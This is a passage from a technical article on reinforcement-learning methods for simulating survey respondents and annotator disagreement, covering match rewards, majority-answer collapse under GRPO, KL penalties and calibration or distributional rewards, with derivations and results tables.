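To test whether the arguments used in supervised training were responsible, Berdoz and colleagues generated a progressive set and a conservative set. The progressive arguments made right-wing candidates much harder to predict, and the conservative arguments made left-wing candidates somewhat harder to predict. Neither set consistently improved predictions for the side it favoured. The conservative arguments produced almost the same shifts on the map as the original mixed ones, so the researchers suspected the base model rather than the arguments.

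### Whose reasons does the model write?

One US question asks whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem". Before training, Llama answered no, because "everyone deserves an equal shot at succeeding in life". After training on the answers of a right-wing respondent, it answered yes and wrote that "some inequality in wealth and opportunity is inevitable and indeed necessary" as an incentive for hard work and innovation. It added that everyone should have access to basic necessities and opportunities.

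The new answer is a better prediction for this respondent, but that doesn't mean the model endorses the view. The reasoning is a familiar conservative argument, but ANES doesn't record why the respondent agreed. They may have been thinking of incentives, or they may believe that life is unfair and government can't fix it. Either explanation followed by "yes" would earn the same correctness reward, so GRPO reinforces whichever explanation came before the matching answer.

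Some of the reasoning is unlikely to be the person's own. A model of a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power stations because they might undermine the country's policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Berdoz and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would make that argument in this context. Another model began by defending same-sex marriage and went on to discuss the need for areas free of prostitution.

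Zhang, McKeown and Muresan checked whether the model's reasoning supports its own answer. They gave the reasoning to a second model, without naming the demographic group, and asked it to infer the answer. On OpinionQA, the inferred answer matched Llama's final answer 79.1 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 70.3 per cent afterwards. Agreement barely changed on a second dataset, about moral dilemmas. The researchers read 20 of the mismatched explanations from that second dataset and found that all of them weighed several points of view, which can make the conclusion hard to identify. They didn't do the same for OpinionQA, where agreement fell.

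Testing whether a model gives a person's own reasons requires people who have stated them. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and to explain each rating. The researchers coded the explanations under headings such as price and trust in the evidence. Adding these codes to data about the women and the products reduced the average error in predicting ratings from 0.86 to 0.63 points.

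They then had a language model guess the reasons without seeing the explanations or ratings. On 30 difficult cases, predictions based on the women's own reasons were off by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.76 without any reasons, 1.85 with reasons shuffled between cases, and 2.28 with the model's guesses. Using the model's guesses was therefore worse than using no reasons. The model tended to repeat the product's selling points, even for women who had rejected them. The study is small, the women explained their ratings only after giving them, and the model had no reinforcement learning on survey answers. Still, it shows that plausible reasons can be badly wrong about a particular person.

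Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about written reasoning in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They trained a model to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles, with a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the real share. After training, its reasoning referred more often to psychological factors and cognitive biases. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a program that always picks the option with the higher expected value, the reasoning changed to fit, so it does reflect patterns in the data. It can suggest hypotheses about why people choose as they do, but a reward for predicting choices can't confirm them. The reasoning also didn't improve the predictions, which were about as accurate as those from supervised training.

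### Other ways to simulate respondents

Training a separate model for every person is expensive, which is mainly why Berdoz and colleagues covered so few people. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on everybody's answers and then adds a small correction for each person. The correction needs about 2 per cent of the storage of an earlier method that gives each person a full set of adjustments, and it takes one or two minutes to train on 20 to 40 answers. With Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy on a Pew survey about trust in science to 79.7 per cent, from 70.5 per cent for an ordinary shared model. But on the General Social Survey, with a different base model, the personalized version scored 46.1 per cent, lower than the 56.5 per cent of one of the shared models.

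Another option is to give a single shared model each respondent's characteristics in the prompt. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, did this with 12 characteristics, including age, party and religion. After training with a reward for matching each person's answer, the model correctly predicted 51.6 per cent of new people's answers to questions it had seen in training. Drawing answers at random in proportion to each question's overall results would score 46.4 per cent. On new questions the model scored 53.5 per cent, only two points more than before training. It also gave the most common answers too often, which Ma and colleagues address by rewarding the model for matching the whole distribution of answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar problem in simulations of real respondents, where scores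 were about right on average but varied too little from person to person.

Predicting one person's answer and reproducing the spread of answers across a group may call for different training. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Supervised training reproduced the spread of answers best, while training on pairs of better and worse predictions predicted individuals' answers most accurately.

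A model can also match the percentages for each survey question but combine the answers in ways real people don't. Suppose half of a population is both satisfied with life and happy, and the other half is neither. A model that answers the two questions independently can match both percentages, but a quarter of its simulated people will be satisfied but unhappy. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured the consistency of simulated answers with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to related questions are more strongly correlated. They trained one model to predict how often people choose each answer and another to generate completed questionnaires, then reweighted the questionnaires to match the first model's predictions.

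In one test on a European values survey, this method and ordinary question-by-question training matched the answers to single questions equally well. But the average error in alpha was 0.03 for this method and 0.49 for ordinary training. A match reward that scores each answer separately can't detect this kind of error either, because it doesn't check whether the answers fit together.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single number gives a model too little information to learn to imitate people. In its method, DITTO, a judge model scores an attempt and writes a critique of it. The policy tries again with the critique in its prompt, and GRPO trains it on both attempts so that it learns to do without the critique. Across ten tasks, the average score was 0.53 before training, 0.68 with ordinary GRPO and 0.73 with DITTO.

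The tasks include role play, negotiation and imitating chatbot users, but not surveys. Critiques may be less useful for surveys, because a judge can detect that a simulated buyer negotiates clumsily but cannot determine why a particular voter opposes a tax unless the voter has explained it.

### Adding predictions to real surveys

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, propose a use for predictions that are often wrong. Their method, prediction-powered inference, needs a survey and a much larger file, such as census data, that describes people from the same population but lacks their answers. A model predicts answers for everyone in both. The estimate is then

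average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of people in the census file support a policy, but real support among the people surveyed is 5 points lower than the model predicted for them. Subtracting those 5 points gives an estimate of 55 per cent. The survey corrects the model's bias, and the large census file reduces the effect of chance in who took part in the survey.

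The benefit depends on R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain. A survey of n people becomes about as precise as one of n / (1 − R²) people, so an R² of 0.10 improves precision as much as adding 11 per cent more respondents. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two US surveys. For estimates of averages, models trained on survey data improved precision as much as adding about 7 to 12 per cent more respondents, and language models improved it less.

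Models like those of Berdoz and colleagues wouldn't fit this role directly, because each needs dozens of answers from the person it simulates, and the people in a census file have given none. Li and colleagues instead intend to use their models to estimate how past respondents would answer a new question, before paying to contact them again. They too describe the predictions as a complement to asking people.

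## What does a match reward do when people disagree?

Ma and colleagues trained a model to match individual survey answers, and it came to give the most common answers too often. A match reward tends to have this effect wherever people disagree, because the best way to match a randomly chosen person is to always give the most popular answer. Developers can slow this process or stop it partway with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting answers, but those answers may be nothing like the annotators'.

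### Why the majority answer wins

Take the comment that six of ten annotators called hateful. Let p be the probability that the policy answers "hateful", and let the key be the vote of an annotator drawn at random. The policy earns the reward when both say "hateful" or both say "not hateful":

P(match) = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

| How the policy answers | p | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
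| Never "hateful" | 0 | 40% |
| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | 50% |
| In proportion to the votes | 0.6 | 52% |
| Always "hateful" | 1 | 60% |

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the policy answers "hateful", so the best policy always gives that answer. A policy that reproduces the annotators' split matches the label eight percentage points less often. In general, if a share s of annotators holds the majority view and the policy gives that view with probability p, the chance of a match is (1 − s) + (2s − 1)p, which rises with p whenever s is more than half.

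With more than two options, the winning answer doesn't need a majority. If survey respondents split 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent over five options, always choosing the first matches 35 per cent of them, while choosing each option as often as respondents did matches 26.5 per cent on average. The best policy under a match reward therefore always gives an answer that nearly two thirds of respondents did not choose.

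Supervised fine-tuning on the same votes instead maximizes the average log probability the model gives to each recorded answer. Here that average is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns "yes" a 70 per cent probability of being right. Supervised training favours keeping the 70–30 split, while GRPO pushes the model towards answering "yes" every time.

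### The same derivation for GRPO

If developers try to preserve the split by storing all ten votes and drawing a new one at random as the key for each group of answers, training still favours the majority label on average. Suppose that three of the policy's eight answers are "hateful". As before, each of the three has an advantage of +1.29 if the key is "hateful" and −1.29 if it is "not hateful". The key is "hateful" 60 per cent of the time, so the average advantage of a "hateful" answer is 0.2 × 1.29 ≈ +0.26. The average for each of the five "not hateful" answers is about −0.15.

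The general result concerns the policy's logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rises and falls with p. For a large group, the steps are:

1. If the key is "hateful", each "hateful" answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each "not hateful" answer has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).
2. A "hateful" answer pushes the logit by (1 − p) times its advantage, and a "not hateful" answer pushes it by −p times its advantage. Averaged over the group, the push is √(p(1 − p)).
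3. If the key is "not hateful", every advantage changes sign, and the push is −√(p(1 − p)).
4. The key is "hateful" with probability s, so

expected push = (2s − 1) × √(p(1 − p))

With s = 0.6, the push is 0.1 at p = 0.5, about 0.098 at p = 0.6 and 0.06 at p = 0.9. It weakens as the policy becomes more certain, but never turns negative. The policy matches the annotators' split at p = 0.6, yet the push away from that split is almost at its strongest there. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation have an expected push proportional to (2s − 1) × p(1 − p), which has the same sign.

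Storing only the majority label is the same as setting s = 1, which makes the push five times as strong. Keeping the individual votes therefore slows the collapse on this comment but doesn't change the end result. The same reasoning applies to datasets with one vote per comment, as long as the model can't tell which of many similar comments received the dissenting votes.

The formula gives an average, and a single group can move the policy the other way. On this comment, 40 per cent of keys push the policy towards the minority answer. A policy that starts almost certain of the minority answer may also never learn the majority answer. If p is 0.01, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no "hateful" answer, so the policy learns nothing from them.

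A match reward can push a model toward a single answer even when people are evenly split. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing expected reward causes this collapse, whichever algorithm is used. In their analysis, the update to each answer equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common answers are reinforced faster than rare ones with the same reward.

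Suppose ten annotators split evenly between "hateful" and "not hateful", and the policy answers "hateful" 50 per cent of the time, "not hateful" 30 per cent and "can't tell" 20 per cent. Nobody voted "can't tell", so it never matches. The average reward is 0.4, and the other two answers each have an advantage of 0.1 (without dividing by the standard deviation). But the update multiplies the advantage by the answer's probability, so it is 0.05 for "hateful" and only 0.03 for "not hateful". The policy moves towards "hateful" because it already gave that answer more often, even though the annotators were evenly split.

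### What a penalty changes

These derivations leave out the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the penalty's weight, the best policy has a simple form, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to predict where training ends:

final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(expected reward / β)

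For the six-to-four comment, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so training multiplies the starting odds in favour of "hateful" by e^(0.2/β). The table gives the final probability of "hateful" for three starting models:

| Penalty weight β | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

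If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving the majority answer 60 per cent of the time only when the penalty weight is about 0.49. If it starts out giving the majority answer 20 per cent of the time, the two answers end up equally likely at a weight of 0.144. A heavier penalty leaves the minority answer ahead, and a lighter one puts the majority answer ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight, and at that weight even this modest gap in reward makes the odds in favour of the majority answer extremely large.

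A penalty weight tuned for one comment also gives the wrong result on others. With a weight of 0.49, a policy that starts out choosing each label equally often would call a comment "hateful" 84 per cent of the time when nine in ten annotators do, and only 88 per cent of the time when all of them do. A penalty strong enough to preserve disagreement therefore keeps the policy from fully learning the answers everyone agrees on. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same trade-off on planning tasks, where the penalty preserved some variety in the model's answers but lowered training accuracy.

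The exact figures depend on how the developers compute the penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric, so measuring it from the policy to the starting model gives a different result from measuring it the other way. The formula above assumes the first direction, which is more common. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that GRPO's original penalty effectively works in the opposite direction once training has settled.

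From an even start and with groups of two answers, Vojnovic and Yun's formula puts the policy at 71 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 89 per cent with a weight of 0.05. For very large groups in which every answer is scored against the same vote, their general condition gives about 85 and 98.5 per cent at those weights. Stopping the policy at 60 per cent takes a weight of 0.48 with groups of two and about 0.98 with very large groups, so developers who change the group size would have to tune the weight again. The default in TRL, a common training library, was 0.04 when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, which would take the policy to 91 per cent even with groups of two.

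Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the penalty matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to solve database queries in five styles. After GRPO with the common direction, most of its answers to a question were in a single style, while the opposite direction preserved much more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the penalty's weight, the gaps between rewards and the starting probabilities. The figures for the comment fit both views. At a weight of 0.05, the opposite direction leaves the minority answer with 11 per cent instead of 2, still far below 40.

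### Collapse in trained models

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on real opinions. The researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, which gives the share of people in many countries who chose each answer to a survey question. A model with 9 billion parameters had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a named country. They trained it on 32,372 combinations of question and country and tested it on 1,154 combinations from 510 new questions.

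Gao and colleagues designed their reward to reproduce the spread of opinion. An answer gets a higher reward if more respondents chose it, and a penalty if it repeats other answers in its group. But when a group has only two answers, a repeat lowers both rewards equally, and GRPO cancels the penalty when it subtracts the group average. This leaves the share of respondents who chose each answer, which is the expected value of a match reward. The experiment with groups of two therefore tests match rewards, although the researchers did not intend it to.

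The model collapsed within 50 training steps. After 200 steps, it gave the same answer at least 90 per cent of the time on 97 per cent of test items. Gao and colleagues measured its error by adding up the squared differences between the model's share and the human share for each option. Training on human opinion raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49. The error can rise even when the model chooses the right majority answer. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, always giving the majority answer has an error of 0.32, while tossing a coin has an error of 0.02. The runs had no KL penalty, so they show the effect of the reward with nothing opposing it.

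Most other evidence comes from mathematics and code. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) cites several studies in which RLVR made a model's outputs less diverse. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models are right more often on a single attempt, but they can be less likely than the starting model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. A reward of 1 or 0 can't prevent this, because a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that writes many different correct ones.

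In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) examined which correct answers GRPO reinforces in theorem proving. Their model made 32 attempts at each proof, and a program checked every step. They ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and found that training usually made the most likely proofs more likely, but almost never did so for the rarest. The trained model solved more theorems than the starting model with up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer with hundreds. Raising the penalty weight from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped this decline but brought little improvement, and the rarest proofs still became only slightly more likely.

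Sinha and colleagues blame GRPO's objective for favouring answers that are already likely, while He and colleagues suspect the optimizer, because in principle the objective gives rare correct answers no less weight than common ones. The dispute matters little for the choice between "hateful" and "not hateful", since the majority answer has the higher expected reward either way, but it matters more for the reasoning that comes before the answer. People may call a comment hateful because it contains a slur, mocks a religion or hints at violence, and all three explanations earn the same reward. If GRPO favours what is already likely, the policy may come to write only the explanation that was most likely at the start of training.

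### Can reasoning models predict disagreement?

A model could also estimate how people would split, instead of giving an answer of its own. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models trained with RLVR, such as DeepSeek-R1, with RLHF models that share the same base. They tried 60 set-ups:

- three kinds of reasoning (an RLHF model that answers directly, an RLHF model that reasons step by step, and an RLVR model)
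- five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters
- prompts with and without five worked examples
- two ways of obtaining the prediction (asking the model what percentage of annotators would say yes, or sampling ten answers and counting them)

The five datasets cover hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Ni and colleagues used two measures, because each misses errors that the other detects:

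- Variance correlation. If a share p of annotators says yes, the variance of their votes is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. The measure is the correlation between predicted and actual variance across items. It rewards a model for knowing which items divide people, but a model that predicts 20 per cent "yes" when the truth is 80 per cent has the variance exactly right.
- Distributional alignment. This is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 90 per cent "hateful" for the six-to-four comment is off by 30 percentage points.

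The RLVR models had the smaller gap in only 18 per cent of 50 comparisons on items where at least a third of annotators dissented (200 items per dataset). They had the smaller gap in 62 per cent of comparisons on randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed. Overconfidence would explain both results, since it widens the gap only slightly when votes are near-unanimous but a lot when they are divided. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because RLHF models did better on divided items in 70 per cent of comparisons when they reasoned step by step. Forcing the RLVR models to reason for longer made no significant difference on those items.

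The table gives the average gap on divided items, in percentage points, for prompts without examples. ModernBERT is a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on vote shares for up to 2,000 items from each dataset.

| | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 27 | 23 | 29 | 28 | 22 |
| RLHF, step by step | 20 | 21 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
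| RLVR | 24 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| ModernBERT | 9 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

The RLVR models did worse than step-by-step RLHF models on every dataset, but better than direct answers on four of the five. ModernBERT was the most accurate on all but hate speech. Ni and colleagues take this result as evidence that human labels are valuable.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. At least a third of annotators dissented on each of these items, so a program that always predicted an even split would be off by at most 17 points and would beat every language-model average in the table. On randomly chosen chatbot preferences, ModernBERT's variance correlation was 0.003, so it could not predict which pairs would divide people. The case for human labels is stronger on the other four datasets, where DeBERTa, another small model trained on vote shares, had a higher variance correlation than any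 of the large models. On hate speech, DeBERTa's correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model.

Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart made different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, the RLVR model's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way. The RLHF model's reasoning focused more on annotators' different backgrounds, although both models had the same prompt.

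This is only indirect evidence about match rewards on opinions. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from tasks with single correct answers, such as mathematics and code, and the smaller reasoning models learned by imitating its output. None of them trained on contested opinion labels. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models in each pair differ in other parts of their training, and the smallest "RLHF" model belongs to the Tulu family, whose developers coined the term RLVR. The results suggest that training on single-answer tasks may make a model worse at predicting divided votes, but they don't show what would happen if the model were rewarded for matching the votes themselves.

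### Decisions and descriptions

Collapsing to the majority answer is acceptable when someone has to decide and majority rule is a fair way to do it. A website, for example, must either keep the comment or remove it. If it removed such comments at random 60 per cent of the time, it would please fewer annotators on average than if it always removed them, and it would treat identical comments differently. Some researchers argue that even moral reasoning does not require diverse answers.

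Majority rule is harder to defend if the same people lose every time. Suppose the four dissenters belong to a religious minority and the comments are jokes about their faith. A collapsed policy would overrule them on every joke, even when nearly half of the annotators agreed with them. The match reward can't reveal this because it doesn't include who cast which vote.

Collapse is a fault when people read the output as a description of opinion. If a researcher asked a collapsed model to label the comment 1,000 times, it would answer "hateful" about 1,000 times, whereas about 600 of 1,000 real people would. If real support for a policy fell from 51 to 49 per cent, retraining on the new answers could turn unanimous simulated support into unanimous opposition. Developers who used the model in place of human annotators would also lose the minority view from their new labels.

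Collapse onto the majority label is also a fault when moderators rely on the model to flag disputed comments for human review. A collapsed policy answers "hateful" every time, whether the annotators split six to four or all agreed. Its confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because, as Ni and colleagues point out, a model can be fully and correctly confident that "hateful" is the majority label when 40 per cent of people disagree. Moderators would do better to ask the model to estimate the split. In 98 per cent of Ni and colleagues' comparisons on divided items, the estimate a model stated directly was closer to the real votes than a count of ten sampled answers. A match reward doesn't reward better estimates, because it scores only the final label.

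## Can the reward be the whole spread of opinions?

Developers can ask a model what share of annotators would call a comment hateful, and reward it for stating a figure close to the real share. The model then doesn't have to take one side of a dispute. But some plausible formulas for rewarding stated percentages still favour certainty, just as a match reward does.

### The Brier score

Suppose the policy states a probability q that a randomly chosen annotator will answer "hateful". The simplest reward is the probability the policy gave to the annotator's answer, which is q after a "hateful" vote and 1 − q after a "not hateful" vote. For the six-to-four comment, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when the policy states 100 per cent. This is the same average as for a match reward.

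The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, squares the error instead. If y is 1 for a "hateful" vote and 0 for a "not hateful" vote, the loss is (y − q)². When a share s of annotators votes "hateful", the average is

expected loss = s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q² = (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The term s(1 − s) depends only on the annotators, so the policy can't change it. The term (q − s)² is zero only when q equals s, so the policy does best by stating the true share. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For the six-to-four comment:

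| Stated share of "hateful" votes | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The reward is the negative of the loss. Even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.24, because nobody can know which annotator will be drawn. When there are more than two options, developers sum the squared errors over all the options.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded answer, is also proper, but it penalises false certainty much more heavily. A policy that gives "hateful" a probability of 100 per cent has an infinite loss if even one annotator disagrees.

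### Training on one vote per comment

The derivation requires only one of the ten votes, drawn at random, and the policy still does best on average by stating 60 per cent. A dataset with one annotator per comment can therefore teach a model the spread of opinion, provided it has many similar comments.

A single vote is a very noisy guide, though. If the vote is "hateful", which happens 60 per cent of the time, a policy that stated 80 per cent scores better than one that stated 60. The honest figure wins in the long run only because overstatement costs more when the vote is "not hateful". GRPO's usual scaling removes this difference in size. Suppose that four answers in a group state 60 per cent and four state 80:

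| | Vote is "hateful" (60% of the time) | Vote is "not hateful" (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Reward for stating 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Advantage of 80%, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 80%, after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |

After the division, each vote counts equally. Because "hateful" votes are more common, the policy learns to state 80 per cent and then, by the same reasoning, moves towards 100. A proper scoring rule with one vote per group prevents this collapse only if the developer skips the division or uses a fixed scale. Scoring each answer against all ten votes also works, because answers stating 60 per cent then always get the higher reward.

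Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured how much noise a single person's answer adds. They trained models to recommend films in reply to Reddit requests, each answered by 5.3 people on average. When they scored the model's lists against one randomly chosen person's suggestions, the choice of person accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the advantages. In 55 per cent of comparisons every list had the same score, so the model learned nothing from them. Scoring against everyone's suggestions reduced the share of such comparisons to 12 per cent.

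They also prove that, with a fixed scale, averaging the reward over all the people removes this noise without changing the expected update. But dividing by the group's standard deviation can then exaggerate small differences. If only one list in a group contains a film that one person in 40 suggested, that list can get the same advantage as it would if all 40 had suggested the film.

Li and colleagues avoid this by giving full credit for any film that anyone suggested. In ten settings, training with one person at a time took 2,000 steps to reach a result that their models matched in 25 to 53 per cent as many. Their reward suits recommendations, where the aim is to cover many good answers, but it doesn't teach a model how common each answer is.

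### Adding a confidence to the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine a match reward with a Brier score. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. With m as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise,

reward = m − (q − m)²

If an answer has probability p of matching and the model states that probability honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to match and stating the true probability that it will.

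Both parts of the reward are necessary. Suppose the key for the six-to-four comment is a randomly drawn vote, and the model may also answer "can't tell", which no annotator chose:

| Answer and stated confidence | Match plus Brier | Brier alone | Match plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hateful", 60% | **0.36** | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| "hateful", 100% | 0.20 | −0.40 | −∞ |
| "not hateful", 40% | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
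| "can't tell", 0% | 0 | **0** | **0** |

With the Brier score alone, the best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. The same strategy is best here with the logarithmic score, even with a match reward added. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't be the best strategy with their formula.

Under RLCR the policy still answers "hateful" every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which builds on RLCR, describes the accuracy that RLCR encourages as generating the highest-probability answer. The minority view can appear only in the stated confidence, and only if the answer key reflects it. If developers draw a new vote as the key each time, the correct confidence is 60 per cent. If they store the majority label instead, "hateful" always matches and the correct confidence is 100 per cent.

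A confidence of 60 per cent can also mean two things. The model may predict that six in ten annotators will call the comment hateful. Or it may fail to interpret the comment's slang, and assign a 60 per cent chance that everyone will call it hateful. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the model. Moderators would want this distinction, because a second opinion from someone who knows the slang would resolve the uncertainty only in the second case.

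Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions with accepted answers. Most of their results are for Qwen2.5 7B, which they trained on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model sometimes had to guess. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, so 0 is perfect.

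| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Match reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on matches was right 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming certainty every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the match-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced the error to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

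On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model was still overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later trained three models on mathematics and found a larger loss of accuracy in two of them. Replacing a match reward with RLCR lowered accuracy from 56.9 to 54.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, from 59.5 to 52.1 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and only from 66.6 to 66.0 per cent for Qwen3 8B. On unfamiliar tasks, the three models had calibration errors between 0.20 and 0.28 with RLCR, compared with about 0.5 with the match reward.

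None of these tests used contested labels, so they don't show how well a model trained this way would estimate a divided vote. RLCR also trains the model to state its confidence in only one answer. With two options, that number determines the whole distribution, but for a five-option survey question the model would have to give a probability for each option.

### Matching the annotators' shares

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, reward a model for a complete distribution. The model writes a probability for every label, and the program compares these with the annotators' shares:

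reward = H × (1 − D)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. H is the entropy of the annotators' votes, scaled from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. H is meant to give disputed items more weight.

On the six-to-four comment, H is 0.97. The reward is 0.97 for stating 60 per cent, 0.79 for stating 80 per cent and 0.50 for stating 100 per cent. Unlike the Brier score, this distance needs several votes per item. If the target were one randomly drawn vote, the average distance would be 0.54 for stating 60 per cent and 0.40 for stating 100 per cent, so the policy would again learn to state certainty.

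Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on three collections:

- ChaosNLI. For each of 3,113 sentence pairs, 100 people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.
- MSP-Podcast. At least five people chose among eight emotions for each of 12,955 speech clips.
- GoEmotions. At least three people labelled each of 6,567 Reddit comments, and the researchers grouped the labels into six emotions and "neutral".

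For comparison, they trained the same model with the majority label as the correct answer. The reward was the probability the model stated for that label, so the best strategy was to state 100 per cent. In the table, accuracy is how often the model's most probable label matched the annotators' most common one.

| | ChaosNLI distance | ChaosNLI accuracy | MSP-Podcast distance | MSP-Podcast accuracy | GoEmotions distance | GoEmotions accuracy |
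|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.640 | 42.1% | 0.681 | 36.1% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.580 | 48.8% | 0.542 | 59.5% |
| Distribution, without H | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.550 | 48.2% | 0.449 | 61.1% |
| Distribution, with H | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.544 | 49.6% | 0.465 | 60.0% |

On ChaosNLI, training on majority labels made the model better at picking the most common answer but moved its stated probabilities further from the human ones. The distributional reward roughly halved the gap that existed before training and also raised accuracy. Most of the gain occurred even without H. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a model how people's opinions divide.

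The benefit was much smaller on MSP-Podcast, where the distance stayed above 0.5. The target is noisy because each clip has few annotators, and the prompt may also have limited the benefit. For both emotion datasets, the model is prompted to judge how strongly each emotion is present, but the answer key records how many annotators chose it. If a speaker is clearly sad and faintly angry, every annotator may choose "sad". A model that answers 80 per cent sadness and 20 per cent anger then loses reward even though it followed the instructions.

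A model may also learn to give a spread-out distribution that is wrong. In one ChaosNLI pair, the first sentence is that economists grew tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the second is that they grew tired of both. Annotators split 45 per cent "follows", 17 per cent "neither" and 38 per cent "contradicts". Before training, the model gave 100 per cent to "contradicts". After training, it gave 20 per cent to "follows", 50 per cent to "neither" and 30 per cent to "contradicts", which reflects the disagreement but puts the highest probability on the answer annotators chose least.

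### Does the weight on disputed items work?

Wu and colleagues argue that multiplying the reward by H gives disputed items more influence on training. But every answer in a GRPO group responds to the same item, so H is the same for the whole group. If aᵢ is an answer's reward before weighting, multiplying by H also multiplies the group's mean and standard deviation by H:

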